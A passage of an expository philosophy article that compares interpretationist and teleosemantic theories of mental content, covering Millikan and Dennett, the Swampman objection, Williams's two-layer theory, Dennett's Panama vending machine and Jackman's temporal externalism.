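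The astronomer's belief that a distant star contains helium is a more extreme case, because she may never act on it. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* answers that a belief can be true even if nobody acts on it, because its truth condition is what *would* guarantee the success of actions based on it. This seems right as an account of truth, but actions that nobody has taken can't have contributed to selection. Selection may instead have favoured the abilities she used to form the belief, such as detecting patterns, making inferences and combining concepts. The belief's content would then have to come from how these abilities work together, which the examples of the rat and the frog do little to explain.

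## Where interpretationism and teleosemantics disagree, and how they have been combined

Interpretationism and teleosemantics usually agree about Hana. Both imply that she believes there is water in her glass and wants to drink it. But they can disagree about creatures without a normal history, habits with predictable effects, and people with confused thoughts.

### Present dispositions or history

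Millikan and Dennett both think natural selection matters for understanding the mind, but they disagree a great deal about meaning. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan attributes this to Dennett's treating the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, whereas she does the reverse. For Dennett, a believer is something that is now disposed to behave in a rational pattern. Selection explains why believers exist, but it isn't part of what makes them believers. He also lets a system's surroundings matter, as with a vending machine moved to Panama, where it takes a different coin. For Millikan, to credit someone with a belief is to make a guess about how nature designed that person. This is more like reading a clothes dryer's circuit diagram than describing what the dryer does, because the diagram shows how the manufacturer meant the dryer to work even when it has stopped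 working that way.

Millikan's main argument is that anyone who predicts Hana's behaviour from the intentional stance is relying on an assumption about design. Suppose you can see only one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks there match the streets around Peter's house in Stockholm. You could reasonably expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm if you thought somebody had drawn a map, but not if you thought somebody had spilled ink. Similarly, we see only a tiny part of what Hana would do. We can use her sensible behaviour this morning to predict how she will behave this afternoon only if something has made her sensible in general. Millikan thinks that only natural selection, or something it designed, could have done that.

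Millikan adds that a pattern doesn't explain its own instances. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays, we can infer that Johnny, a boy in the room, was born on a weekday, but this doesn't explain why he was. Similarly, Hana's actions fit a rational pattern, so we have reason to expect her next action to fit it too, but the pattern doesn't explain why she acts as she does. Selection does help explain her actions, because it made her species rational.

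These arguments show why history is good evidence that something has beliefs, but not that history is part of what having beliefs is. Marks that matched all of Stockholm by accident would still get a visitor to Peter's house. Dennett could say that we trust the rational pattern because selection produced it, but that being a believer consists only in having the pattern. The point about explanation doesn't count against Lewis's view either. He took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, so he could explain why Hana reaches for the glass without mentioning her ancestors.

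### Rationality or function

Interpretationists assign a system the contents that make it most reasonable, while teleosemanticists assign the ones that fit its functions. These standards differ because an animal can do what is good for it without being rational. Millikan gives the example of tortoises, which aren't very smart but benefit from growing shells and pulling their heads into them, and have outlasted nearly every other fairly large kind of animal. Tortoises handle most situations with the same few behaviors, whereas a more rational animal varies its response to a stimulus depending on what else is going on.

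The standards can also lead to different conclusions about what a system thinks or wants. Dennett describes a chess computer that constantly gets its queen out early, although its program contains no instruction to do so. He says we can correctly describe it as thinking that it ought to do this. Millikan replies that it depends on how the habit arose. The designers did design the computer to get its queen out early if the habit follows logically from what they built it to do, but not if the habit is only a side effect.

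She compares two men. William insults the people he wants to impress by belittling their accomplishments next to his own. James wins people over by admiring their children and pets, whom he sincerely adores. Anyone who knows them can predict these effects, but William isn't trying to insult people and James isn't trying to win them over. Similarly, we all flatten the carpets we walk on, but nobody thinks we want to.

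An interpretationist can agree with her about James. He would presumably go on admiring babies when their parents weren't listening, so what he does and would do makes more sense if he simply likes babies. An interpreter would get this wrong only if she looked at what James usually does and ignored what he would do in other situations. The interpreter could ask similar questions about the chess computer, such as whether it would still bring out its queen when this plainly loses the game. So these cases are a problem for careless interpretation, but they don't show that function is the right standard.

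### Local and holistic indeterminacy

Interpretationists assign beliefs and desires to the whole system at once, so they can often offset a change to one by changing others. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued similarly that a translator can reinterpret one sentence of a language by reinterpreting enough of the others. Millikan calls this kind of indeterminacy holistic. She accepts that her own theory sometimes leaves contents indeterminate, but she thinks this indeterminacy is local. On her theory, a state's content depends on the history of the mechanisms that make and use it. If that history doesn't settle what one state represents, the indeterminacy doesn't tend to spread to other states.

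She gives several examples. A peacock's tail is a compromise between helping the bird fly and helping it attract a mate. If a sense organ were a similar compromise between carrying two slightly different kinds of information, its signals would be ambiguous. The frog's signal is merely vague, since there may be no principled way to decide whether flicking its tongue helped the frog because a fly was there, or something nutritious, or certain protein molecules. A mechanism with a clear function can also produce ambiguous states in conditions it didn't evolve for. When someone looks through a stereoscope, each eye looks at a different picture but the viewer sees only one, and there is no answer to which of the two it is.

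Millikan treats confused thoughts in the same way. In an example from Saul Kripke, a Frenchman called Pierre hears about "Londres" and comes to believe that it is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and comes to believe that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. Dennett concludes that talk of beliefs is too idealised to settle which propositions Pierre believes. Millikan goes further and explains what has gone wrong. On her account, people are remarkably good at recognising the same thing in new circumstances, but this ability can fail, and its failure has left Pierre with two separate thoughts of one city. The problem affects only his thoughts about London.

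Dennett and Millikan also disagree about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett says there is no fact about exactly which beliefs such a person has. He thinks a stronger realist would have to say that she has particular beliefs that an interpreter can't discover. Millikan replies that a realist can allow that some of the person's states have no content and others have indeterminate content. The realist need only say that there is a fact about which states are which.

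Millikan argues that natural selection can't be indeterminate in Quine's way, because nature has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so there is no network of attitudes to reinterpret. This seems right about selection, but she admits it doesn't settle the question about people. She then argues that each rational animal must have been designed to be rational in some definite way, even if we can observe only its behaviour. This may mean there is a fact about what each of Hana's simpler states is for, but the consequence for the astronomer's belief that a distant star contains helium is less clear. If that belief gets its content from many abilities working together, an indeterminacy in one of them might affect many beliefs.

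Interpretationism and teleosemantics may not disagree much in practice. Dennett thought that a complicated enough system has practically only one good interpretation. Millikan notes that Dennett sometimes says there are no deeper facts to settle what someone believes, and sometimes only that there *may* be none.

### Swampman

Davidson introduced the best-known objection to historical accounts in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by an extraordinary fluke, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate gets to its feet, looks around, and heads for the bank. The argument is:

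1. Swampman is physically just like a normal person, and is disposed to behave in just the same ways.
2. Anything that meets this description has at least some beliefs and desires.
3. Neither natural selection nor learning has given any of Swampman's states a function.
4. According to historical accounts, nothing has beliefs or desires unless selection or learning has given some of its states functions.
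5. So historical accounts imply, falsely, that Swampman has no beliefs or desires.

The second premise doesn't require Swampman to share all of Davidson's thoughts. *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau 2022) allows that a duplicate of Papineau might be unable to think about his wife or Nelson's Column, since it has had no contact with either. But it seems odd to deny that the duplicate could represent that the water it is standing in is wet, or that it would be nicer to sit on the dry bank. Pure interpretationists accept the premise, because Swampman has the same policy as a believer in the same surroundings.

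For some years Papineau replied that a powerful theory can override our intuitions about a marginal case. He recounts in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that he changed his mind when Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student, asked him whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau first considered answering that it would be wrong because they would be conscious, but most people think that cows are conscious and still eat beef. Killing people is clearly worse than killing cows because people make plans and form relationships, and Swamppeople could do neither if they had no beliefs or desires.

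David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar problem about medicine. Suppose a surgeon repairs a patient's brain with a silicon implant, which restores beliefs the patient could no longer form. The implant then turns out to have come together by chance in the laboratory overnight. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant had no history of selection.

In his new reply, Papineau compares beliefs with water. We recognise water by its everyday role, as a colourless, odourless and drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that H2O plays this role. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would be delighted to find a pool of XYZ, a different liquid that plays the same role. This is no objection to chemistry, because chemists only claim to have found out what plays the role in the actual world. Similarly, Papineau says, teleosemanticists claim that states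 with a history of selection play the role of beliefs in the actual world. Something else could play it in a world with Swamppeople, and in that world we would care about whatever did. But if Swamppeople really existed in large numbers, the claim about the actual world would be false.

Teleosemanticists who give this reply reject the fourth premise. They could still agree that Swampman would have beliefs, depending on how the word "belief" applies to imaginary situations. The reply protects the theory but makes it less ambitious, because the theory then describes only the believers that happen to exist, rather than what must be true of *any* system for some of its states to be beliefs.

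By 2022 Papineau had returned to a stronger position, that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent" and so the second premise is false. He was answering Peter Schulte, who had argued that content is not like water. Being made of H2O is what makes something water, because it explains why water behaves as it does. Covering 71 per cent of the Earth doesn't make it water, even though water is the liquid that does so. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain behaviour in the way that being made of H2O does. What Hana's brain states do now depends on their present structure, which Swampman's states could share.

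Papineau replies that the nature of a kind needs to explain why the same features keep occurring together in its members, not how each member comes to have them. For example, swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large beaks or mouths, and an ability to swoop, because similar selective pressures have shaped them to catch insects in the air. Systems that represent things also share many features, although they have evolved separately many times. They usually have different states for a range of related circumstances, can recognise the same thing from very different stimuli (such as a leopard seen from various angles), and adjust their responses by learning. Papineau argues that these features occur together because selection has repeatedly favoured animals that fit their behaviour to their circumstances, and that this is therefore what representation is.

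This is a good explanation of why the features cluster. But Papineau's opponents can accept it and still say that selection causes representational systems to exist without being part of what they are. He implies that nothing could be an aerial insectivore without the right history. But if lightning produced a swallow that caught flies, it would be natural to call it an aerial insectivore.

Millikan gives intuitions about Swampman very little weight. She borrows a comparison from Dennett, who imagined asking physicists whether something would be a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked a magnet's internal alignment. The physicists would reply that if they ever found such a thing, they would have more important worries than what to call it. Dennett was talking about people with sawdust in their heads, but Millikan thinks the same applies to rational behaviour that nothing designed. There are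 no Swampmen, nor even things that briefly look like them. If we did see something rational come about by accident, we would be foolish to expect it to stay rational, because an accident is much more likely to produce a brief, misleading appearance of rationality.

This is good advice about a real stranger, but the argument *stipulates* that Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions. Elsewhere in the same essay, Millikan herself warns against confusing what we could know with what is the case. Andrew Richmond also defends the use of such cases. He agrees that we can't just assume that Swampman is an example of a scientific kind, but thinks we can still use him to examine how scientific explanations work. Scientists sometimes disable part of an animal's brain to find out whether the animal needs it for a certain task. Similarly, we can imagine a person without her history and ask whether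 explanations that mention her representations would work less well.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* offers a compromise, on which Swampman has beliefs and desires but they have no truth or satisfaction conditions. His brain contains a model of the world that, like Davidson's, sometimes tracks his surroundings and sometimes guides his actions. This is enough for beliefs and desires, but nothing determines what the model is *supposed* to match. Similarly, you could use a rock that happened to have the same shape as Davidson's house to work out the layout of the house, but the rock wouldn't represent the house. We can assign contents to Swampman's states for convenience, as long as we remember that we could also treat them as a very inaccurate model of some bizarre other world.

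The compromise separates the status question from the content question and makes Swampman's success easy to explain, since his model matches his surroundings. But it is hard to understand what a belief is if it can't be true or false.

### Historically optimised or structured as if optimised

Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, holds a version of teleosemantics in which a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimiser, such as a person or natural selection, helped to produce it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict a lot about it by assuming that it is good for some purpose, whether or not anything made it that way. Davidson's thoughts are optimised in both senses but Swampman's only structurally, so whether Swampman's thoughts mean anything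 depends on which sense the theory requires.

If structure is enough for meaning, Swampman's thoughts have meaning, but so do some things that seem meaningless. Atoms in a gas constantly rearrange, and the universe contains so much gas that some of it will probably spell out "1+1=2" at some moment. This pattern looks optimised to express a truth, so on this view it would mean that one and one make two. Requiring a history of optimisation avoids this result, but then Swampman's thoughts mean nothing.

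One might reply that the pattern doesn't really look optimised, because anyone who expected gas to form true equations would nearly always be wrong. Demski doubts this reply works. The expectation is wrong for gas in general but very accurate for this patch of gas at this moment, and we want to be able to ask what an individual thing means. Swampman is also a fluke, so if we dismissed the gas for being untypical, we might have to dismiss him too. Demski thinks the choice between the two senses is fairly open.

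James Diacoumis, whose comments prompted Demski's essay, argues that we can accept Swampman's thoughts without accepting the gas. Swampman has mechanisms that produce internal states and others that use those states to guide his behaviour, while the gas has neither. If somebody read the equation, the meaning would come from the reader. This seems to be the best way to avoid the problem, although Diacoumis admits that without a history it may be unclear which of several possible users a state is for. He also thinks that anyone who relies on structure alone has given up teleosemantics. If we judge whether something is optimised by how well assuming so predicts it, that does sound a lot like taking the intentional stance.

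### Williams's two layers

Robert Williams combines interpretationism and teleosemantics. He told the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions (2015) of his long interest in arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can fit a person's evidence and actions as well as sensible ones. In his 2020 book, *The Metaphysics of Representation*, he tries to show why the crazy interpretations are wrong and how a purely physical world could contain beliefs and desires.

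In a summary of the book with the same title, Williams (2021) starts with the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip's bending represents a certain range of temperatures because its function in the thermostat is to be produced by them. Williams gives a similar account of perception, drawing on Neander. A state of Hana's visual system represents a round red thing in front of her if its function is to be produced by round red things in front of her. Intentions work the other way round, so a state of the system that controls her movements represents reaching forward if its function is to produce that movement.

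Williams doesn't think this simple account can cover beliefs and desires. Suppose Sally has good evidence that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, and believes that it will, but it falls down in the night. Her belief did not come from the fact it represents, because there was no such fact, yet nothing in her has malfunctioned. Similarly, Harry wants world peace and doesn't bring it about, but only because his influence is limited. Many teleosemanticists would look for a more sophisticated account of functions at this point. Williams turns to interpretation:

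1. The functions of Sally's perceptual states determine what they represent, which gives us her evidence.
2. The functions of the states that control her movements determine what she intends to do.
3. The correct interpretation of the states in between is the one that makes her most rational, given her evidence and what she is disposed to do.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz imagines that an enemy throws a rock at Sally, one of our ancestors who lived before language, and she moves out of the way. Presumably she believes that the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want it to hit her. But we could also suppose that she believes it is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. Both interpretations explain why she moved. The second makes her much less rational, because her perception has the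 function of being produced by things coming towards her, and because she has good reason to want to avoid pain.

Rationality here has to mean more than what Williams calls structural rationality, which is being consistent and choosing suitable means to one's ends. Suppose Hana has seen a lot of green grass and concludes that the grass in the next valley is green too. On a twisted interpretation, her concept *green* stands for being green if observed and not green if unobserved. This interpretation fits all the grass she has seen equally well, and it needn't make her beliefs inconsistent. But it means that she has seen a lot of green grass and concluded that unseen grass is some other colour. Williams rules this out by requiring *substantive* rationality, which includes responding well to one's reasons for believing and acting.

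### What the combination achieves

Williams's theory answers several objections to earlier accounts. It rules out the upside-down interpretation, on which Hana wants to get soaked and always fails, because that interpretation makes her unreasonable. The astronomer's belief about helium can have content even if she never acts on it, because it is what she ought to conclude from her observations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson objected that an interpreter can't use charity until she knows what evidence a person has. Williams answers this by working out, without using charity, what the person perceives.

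Williams needed two attempts to deal with Blockhead. In the book, he required each of a believer's core beliefs to correspond to a separate inner state, which Blockhead, as a lookup table, doesn't have. Pautz objects that this also excludes a version of Sally whose brain is a neural network without separate states for separate beliefs, although she might well be a believer. He also thinks the requirement can lead Williams to attribute a belief to someone who plainly lacks it. Suppose a certain brain state has always made Sally run from lions, and one day a pebble triggers it and she reaches for the pebble. Williams would have to say that for a moment she secretly believed there was a lion there.

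In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) drops the requirement and says that the right kind of interpretation depends on how a creature's mind works. If it thinks in something like sentences, we should assign contents to the parts of those sentences, and if it thinks in something like maps, we should interpret the maps. An interpretation suited to Sally can't be the right one for Blockhead, because its insides are too different from hers. This allows the neural network to have beliefs and desires, but to exclude a lookup table we still have to know which inner structures are capable of thought. Williams doesn't discuss the pebble in this reply.

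Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks Williams uses more resources than he needs. If perception already represents distances, Hana's concept of a metre could inherit its content from what she sees. She could then think about things much too far away to see, such as a tree 200 metres off, and we wouldn't need to ask which interpretation is most reasonable. Williams replies that the functions of perceptual states may not be precise enough for this. Another relation could match "a metre apart" everywhere Hana and her ancestors have ever been, but differ from it further away. A perceptual state with the function of responding to things a metre apart would probably also have the function of responding to things in this other relation. If so, something else has to explain why she is thinking about metres.

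Chalmers also doubts that substantive rationality helps determine what people think. We can easily imagine someone completely amoral and, with a little more effort, someone who never learns from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. He concludes that deduction and means-end reasoning probably matter for content, while morality and induction probably don't. However, Williams requires only that the correct interpretation make a person as rational as possible, and there may be no interpretation on which an amoral person comes out moral. Chalmers's examples do show that we can often tell what unreasonable people think, so a theory that relies on reasonableness has to explain how.

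Imogen Dickie worries that Williams makes content depend too much on living in a cooperative world. In her example, Sally notices that red balls turn upwards and concludes that they all do, but in fact a demon is hitting them upwards on a whim. Williams had argued that twisted substitutes for properties like redness are unsuitable for explanations. But colour doesn't explain how these balls move, so his argument no longer seems to favour redness over a twisted substitute. Williams replies that "red balls turn upwards" is still a good explanation of what Sally has seen, even though it is false, and that she is justified in believing it.

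Because the theory uses functions to explain perception, it inherits the dispute over whether the rat's state represents something red or something edible. Williams follows Neander in looking at what produces the state. The theory also relies on facts about what people *ought* to believe and do, which Williams treats as an extra ingredient beyond the physical facts. Chalmers replies that explaining the mind in natural terms would then require explaining rationality in natural terms too, which is a huge task. Felappi, in *The Metaphysics of Representation by J. Robert G. Williams*, suspects that the combination may not appeal to either side. People who like functions because they belong to natural science may not want these further facts, and people who accept such facts may see little reason to bring in functions.

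Finally, Swampman is still a problem. Pautz claims that any exact physical duplicate of Sally would share her experiences, and that the experience she has when she looks at a tomato would give the duplicate a reason to believe that something round is in front of it. Williams considers a duplicate that forms by chance in a world with no other living things, and he denies that its experience would give it any such reason. In his view, something counts as a reason for belief only within a system that has the function of producing true beliefs, and nothing in the duplicate has any function. He admits finding it hard not to think of the duplicate as representing the tomato. But he finds it just as hard not to think that its experience is *supposed* to occur in response to something red, and he thinks that these are the same mistake.

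## States whose content is settled only later

Historical accounts of content imply that Swampman's states have none when he climbs out of the swamp. If he survives, he will soon find out which berries are safe to eat, where the path floods, and what the people in the nearest village call him. Anyone who holds such an account has to say whether his states ever acquire content and, if so, when. The same question arises for a connection in a rat's brain that hasn't yet led the rat to food, and for anything else that does a useful job before being selected for it.

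A state's content might depend on later events in other ways. People can use a word for years in a way that fits two meanings equally well, until something makes them choose. And if the correct interpretation of Hana is the one that makes the best sense of her, perhaps it should make sense of her whole life, including the part she hasn't lived yet.

In the puzzling cases, nothing that has happened so far determines what a state represents. This differs from merely learning a state's content late. If Nora has always wanted to move to Lisbon but tells Hana only after ten years, Hana learns about a desire whose content was fixed all along.

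### A vending machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a soft-drink machine whose coin tester goes into a state, Q, when it accepts a US quarter. The tester makes mistakes, rejecting some good quarters and accepting some worthless slugs. Someone who understood the mechanism well enough could describe a kind of object, K, that would put it into Q just as lawfully as quarters do. So its physics doesn't make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and Ks. According to Dennett, only the intentions of its designers, owners and users make it a quarter detector.

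Now suppose that the machine goes to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa looks different from a US quarter, but those minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock, so the machine accepts them. The move changes which coin counts as a slug, from the quarter-balboa to the US quarter, but it changes nothing inside the machine. Nothing inside distinguishes it from a machine that the Panamanian government had ordered specially.

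After ten years of accepting US quarters, the machine accepts its first quarter-balboa. Dennett asks whether this is a correct detection or "a sort of force-of-habit error", and answers that it depends on how the machine came to be in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is already its function, and its first acceptance correctly means that there is a quarter-balboa. If it arrived by mistake or coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing. Its new owners may notice at once how useful it is and keep it for that reason, and from then on its acceptances mean that there is a quarter-balboa. So two machines with the same insides and the same ten years of service could accept the same coin in the same bar, yet only one of them would represent it as a quarter-balboa.

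It is unclear why the misplaced machine's first acceptance should mean nothing. An American factory built the machine to detect US quarters, and a shipping error doesn't obviously cancel that function. On a historical account, the trained rat that bites a red plastic bead still represents food, mistakenly. By the same reasoning, the misplaced machine should still be wrongly signalling a US quarter until its owners decide to keep it for something else.

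Many philosophers would not dispute what Dennett says about vending machines, because they think such machines have meaning only in a borrowed sense. Dennett thinks the same rules apply to people. Suppose Jones has just arrived on a planet that has no horses, only "schmorses", which hardly anybody could tell from horses. He looks out of the window and sees one. Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and John Searle would say that there is a fact about whether he believes he sees a horse or a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. (They might also allow that the move has left him with neither belief.) Dennett denies that there is any such deeper fact. However, a historical account gives Jones's first belief a fairly clear content. His ability to recognise horses developed among horses, so he believes, falsely, that he sees one. His beliefs become hard to describe later, when he has spent several years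 learning about schmorses and correcting his mistakes about them.

### Before the first reward

In the rat example, activation of synapse S1 represents something edible once the brain has eliminated the rival synapse, S2, and kept S1 because it led to food. But S1 also fired before then, making the rat eat a red berry, and the success of that firing explains why S1 survived. The earlier firing may seem to have represented something edible too.

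Suppose that two rats have had identical lives, and S1 now fires for the first time in both. The first rat eats the berry, and its brain strengthens S1. Somebody snatches the berry from the second rat before it can bite. If selection could give content to earlier states, the first rat's state would have represented food and the second's would not, even though the rats, their surroundings and their pasts were alike when S1 fired. Teleosemanticists have a good reason not to say this, because they attribute functions to explain why a trait is there. If the rat eats the berry on Monday, the reward helps to explain why it still has S1 on Tuesday, but not why it had S1 on Monday. So neither rat's first firing had a function or a content.

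It is harder to say exactly when S1 acquires its function, because Garson and Papineau define functions by comparison with rival traits. Suppose the rat has eaten ten red berries and has not yet come across anything blue. S1 has grown stronger, but the rat still has S2. We could say that S1 already has an advantage, since the two synapses compete for influence over the same neuron. But a synapse can strengthen gradually, so there may be no first firing with content. Dennett raises the same problem when he asks how long a track record the machine needs in its new job. This vagueness seems harmless, because there are plenty of clear cases on either side.

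Some learned states can have content before they lead to any reward. When a connection between bell and food forms in a dog's brain, it has a derived function, so it can immediately represent that food will follow the bell.

### When Swampman starts to learn

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) reports that two teleosemanticists, Millikan and Neander, deny that Swampman can really learn. In their view, learning has to start with simpler perceptual states, such as states that represent the edges of things, and these have contents only because of evolution. So they think Swampman could do something that looked just like learning, but would acquire only replicas of beliefs and desires.

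Garson and Papineau's theory seems to imply otherwise. Swampman's brain works like a normal one, so it too will keep the connections that lead to food and lose some of the others. If this kind of selection is enough for a function, a few of his synapses may have functions, and their activations may have contents, by the end of his first day. Garson and Papineau can't easily object that the mechanism doing the selecting lacks the ancestry it needs to have a function, because their argument from addiction was that learned functions needn't derive from the function of the learning mechanism.

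Lalor explores the possibility that Swampman's states acquire content much sooner. Suppose he appears just as Lalor, whom he duplicates, is about to shoo away a fly. Both begin to move a hand. Swampman will stop if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he will keep waving, follow it with his eyes and mutter about it. On this proposal, his state is about the fly by then, even if it was about nothing a moment before. Lalor supports this by imagining Swampman being moved from planet to planet, so fast that he never finishes looking at anything. Each planet has its own species of fly-like insect. It would be odd to say that his thoughts were about a different species at each instant. Lalor suggests that he has too little contact with any one place.

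Contact with a fly may explain which insects Swampman would be thinking about if he were thinking about any, but it doesn't yet explain what would make his state mistaken if the thing buzzing round him were a toy. Lalor agrees that content requires standards of this kind, and imagines a process that could supply them by trying Swampman out on various planets and leaving him on one where his eyes, lungs and habits work. There would then be a reason why he and his surroundings match. The Swampman who simply appears in a swamp on Earth goes through no such process, so his match with his surroundings is a coincidence. Lalor finds this very permissive view promising but ultimately prefers a more conservative one.

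Content might instead begin with Swampman's children. Lalor argues that if a population of swamp creatures reproduced, natural selection could favour all their well-adapted traits at once, and the first generation's success would help to explain why the second generation had those traits. It would be strange, though, if Swampman's daughter had beliefs and he never did.

### Functions defined by future prospects

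In 1987 John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a theory of functions that removes the delay. On their view, a trait has a function if it gives the creature a disposition that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. Roughly, what matters is that

P(survival | trait) > P(survival | no trait),

not that the trait has ever helped anything to survive. If we combine this with a teleosemantic account of content, S1 can represent food the first time it fires, provided that eating red things improves the rat's prospects. The rat that loses its berry represents food too. Swampman's states can also have contents from the beginning.

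Although these functions concern the future, they don't depend on what actually happens in it. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and S1 can likewise have good prospects even if the rat dies that afternoon. So on this theory, content depends on a present fact about what is likely, rather than being settled only later.

The theory has more trouble with the choice of habitat. The rat has only just arrived in a place where red things are edible, and Swampman has no natural habitat. If we use whatever surroundings a creature is in now, a trait's function can change as soon as the creature moves. If we drive the rat to a place where only blue things are edible, S1 no longer improves its chances, so the rat isn't misrepresenting a red bead as food when it bites one. The misplaced vending machine would likewise become a detector of quarter-balboas on arrival, regardless of who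 sent it or why.

A similar problem arises for parts that no longer work. Garson and Papineau think malfunction is hard to explain on theories of function that don't appeal to selection. A heart too diseased to pump doesn't improve its owner's prospects, so it is hard to see how pumping could still be its function. A defender of the forward-looking theory can reply that hearts *normally* improve their owners' prospects. But she then has to explain what makes the diseased organ a heart, and the easiest explanation is that it has the same history as other hearts. So false beliefs are harder to explain on the forward-looking theory, although Swampman has beliefs sooner.

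### Birds, planes and zebras

The vending machine, the synapse and Swampman all begin to perform a function without having been selected for it. In another kind of case, a state or word has a long history of use, but that history fits two contents equally well. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts Mark Wilson's example of an isolated island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders apply the word "ave" to the birds. One of them, Edwin, believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Just as many of his beliefs suggest that "ave" means *bird* as suggest that it means *flying thing*.

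One day Edwin sees a plane in the sky and calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands, he realises it isn't alive and concludes that not all aves are living things. He thinks he has always meant *flying thing* by "ave", and that some of his old beliefs were false. But if he had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have said just as readily that it was not an ave. When it took off, he would have concluded that aves aren't the only things that can fly, and he would have thought he had always meant *bird*.

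Real words have had similar histories. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a kind of zebra found in Kenya. A few years later they introduced "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking kind in what is now Zimbabwe. They then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one kind gradually changes into the other, and classified both as races of a single species. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi before going further south, they would probably have said that Grant's zebra lived across much of East Africa and changed gradually towards the south. The name would then have applied to the whole species.

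Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, gives gold as another example. Platinum passed the early tests for gold, but little of it was in circulation when chemists learned to tell the two apart, so people regarded it as something they had mistaken for gold. In the 1920s, large deposits of platinum were found in South Africa. If that platinum had come into circulation before modern chemistry, people might have counted it as a kind of gold, just as we count two minerals as kinds of jade. Yet we say without hesitation that people in the seventeenth century were talking about gold alone, not about gold or platinum.

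Jackman concludes that events after a thought or utterance can help to determine its content. This view is called temporal externalism. The argument in the 1999 paper is roughly this:

1. What a person means by a word depends on the shared practice that she intends to take part in by using it.
2. The practice includes past use. We can refer to the philosopher Thales, for example, because our use of his name descends from much earlier uses.
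3. Present use will be part of the past of later speakers. So if past use belongs to the practice, later use does too, and it would be arbitrary to say that the practice ends with the latest utterance.
4. Use up to a certain time can leave more than one meaning open, and later use can choose among them without starting a new practice.
5. When this happens, the word has the chosen meaning throughout the practice.
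6. So what a person means by a word can depend on how she or other people use it afterwards.

Not every later change in how a word is used settles what it meant earlier. "Girl" once applied to children of both sexes, and its later narrowing doesn't mean that people who called boys girls were making a mistake. Jackman therefore restricts the fourth step to "accessible" meanings. A meaning is accessible if adopting it would preserve enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and uses, and no rival would preserve significantly more. For Edwin, *bird* and *flying thing* are both accessible, but *boat* isn't.

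The third step is the most doubtful. Past uses of "Thales" helped cause ours, but future uses didn't. Someone who accepts the second step because a causal chain leads to the present speaker therefore has a reason to stop there. Jackman replies that present use helps cause future use, so the two are also causally connected, and that we often describe events by their effects, as when we call John's jump fatal. But the jump would have been the same if John had lived. Calling it fatal only adds what happened next, whereas a content is supposed to describe what was going on in somebody's mind at the time.

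### Settled and unsettled content

To state the view more exactly, Jackman borrows some ideas from the logic of statements about the future. A history is one complete way for the world to go, past and future. If the future is open, many histories pass through the present moment. They are the same up to now and differ afterwards. Let c(s, h) be the content of a state or word s relative to a history h. The content of s is settled at a moment m if and only if

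c(s, h₁) = c(s, h₂) for any two histories h₁ and h₂ that pass through m.

Content is settled when it is the same in every possible continuation. Grant's zebras in Kenya have striped feet and the zebras in Zimbabwe don't. A remark in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet was therefore true relative to the history that actually followed, and false relative to one in which the name came to cover the whole species. The remark's meaning became settled between 1820 and 1840.

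Being unsettled is different from being indeterminate. Suppose someone meets a pair of twins equally often, never together, and uses one name for what she takes to be a single person. Nothing she does later could show that she had meant one twin all along, so it is settled that the name has no determinate reference. The early meaning of "ave" is unsettled, but it may be determinate relative to each history in which the islanders see planes. If they die out before seeing one, it remains indeterminate. Jackman says it is also indeterminate if the community splits and each half settles on a different meaning, because neither half's usage can then settle what their shared ancestors meant.

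If determinism is true, only one history is possible, so the content of everything is already settled. The meaning of "Grant's zebra" was therefore settled in 1820, although no one alive then could have found it out.

### Objections to temporal externalism

Jackman denies that temporal externalism lets the future cause changes in the past. If Grant had said in 1820 that he would never be discussed in a philosophy paper, later events would have made his remark false without changing anything in 1820. In this example, later events affect only whether the remark was true, whereas temporal externalists think they can also affect what the remark was. But that relation isn't causal either, just as later events can make a shot the first of a war without causing any change in the shot.

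A related puzzle is how Edwin could make it true in 1998 that he meant *bird* if he had already meant *bird* in 1987. Jackman answers that what Edwin did in 1998 only settled what he had meant. In 1987 there were possible futures in which he meant something else, and by the end of 1998 there were none.

The objection about explaining action is more serious. Suppose that before any plane arrives, Edwin shoots at an ave because he wants one for supper. According to Jackman, whether his belief was about a bird or a flying thing may depend on events ten years later. But those events can't help explain why he fired. Jackman says this problem already arises for anyone who thinks content depends on other people's use of a word. That isn't quite right, because other people's present and past use, unlike the later events, is already there when the person acts. Jackman adds that we can explain why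 Edwin calls the first plane an ave by saying that he means *flying thing*. But if he means *flying thing* partly because he called the plane an ave, this explanation is circular.

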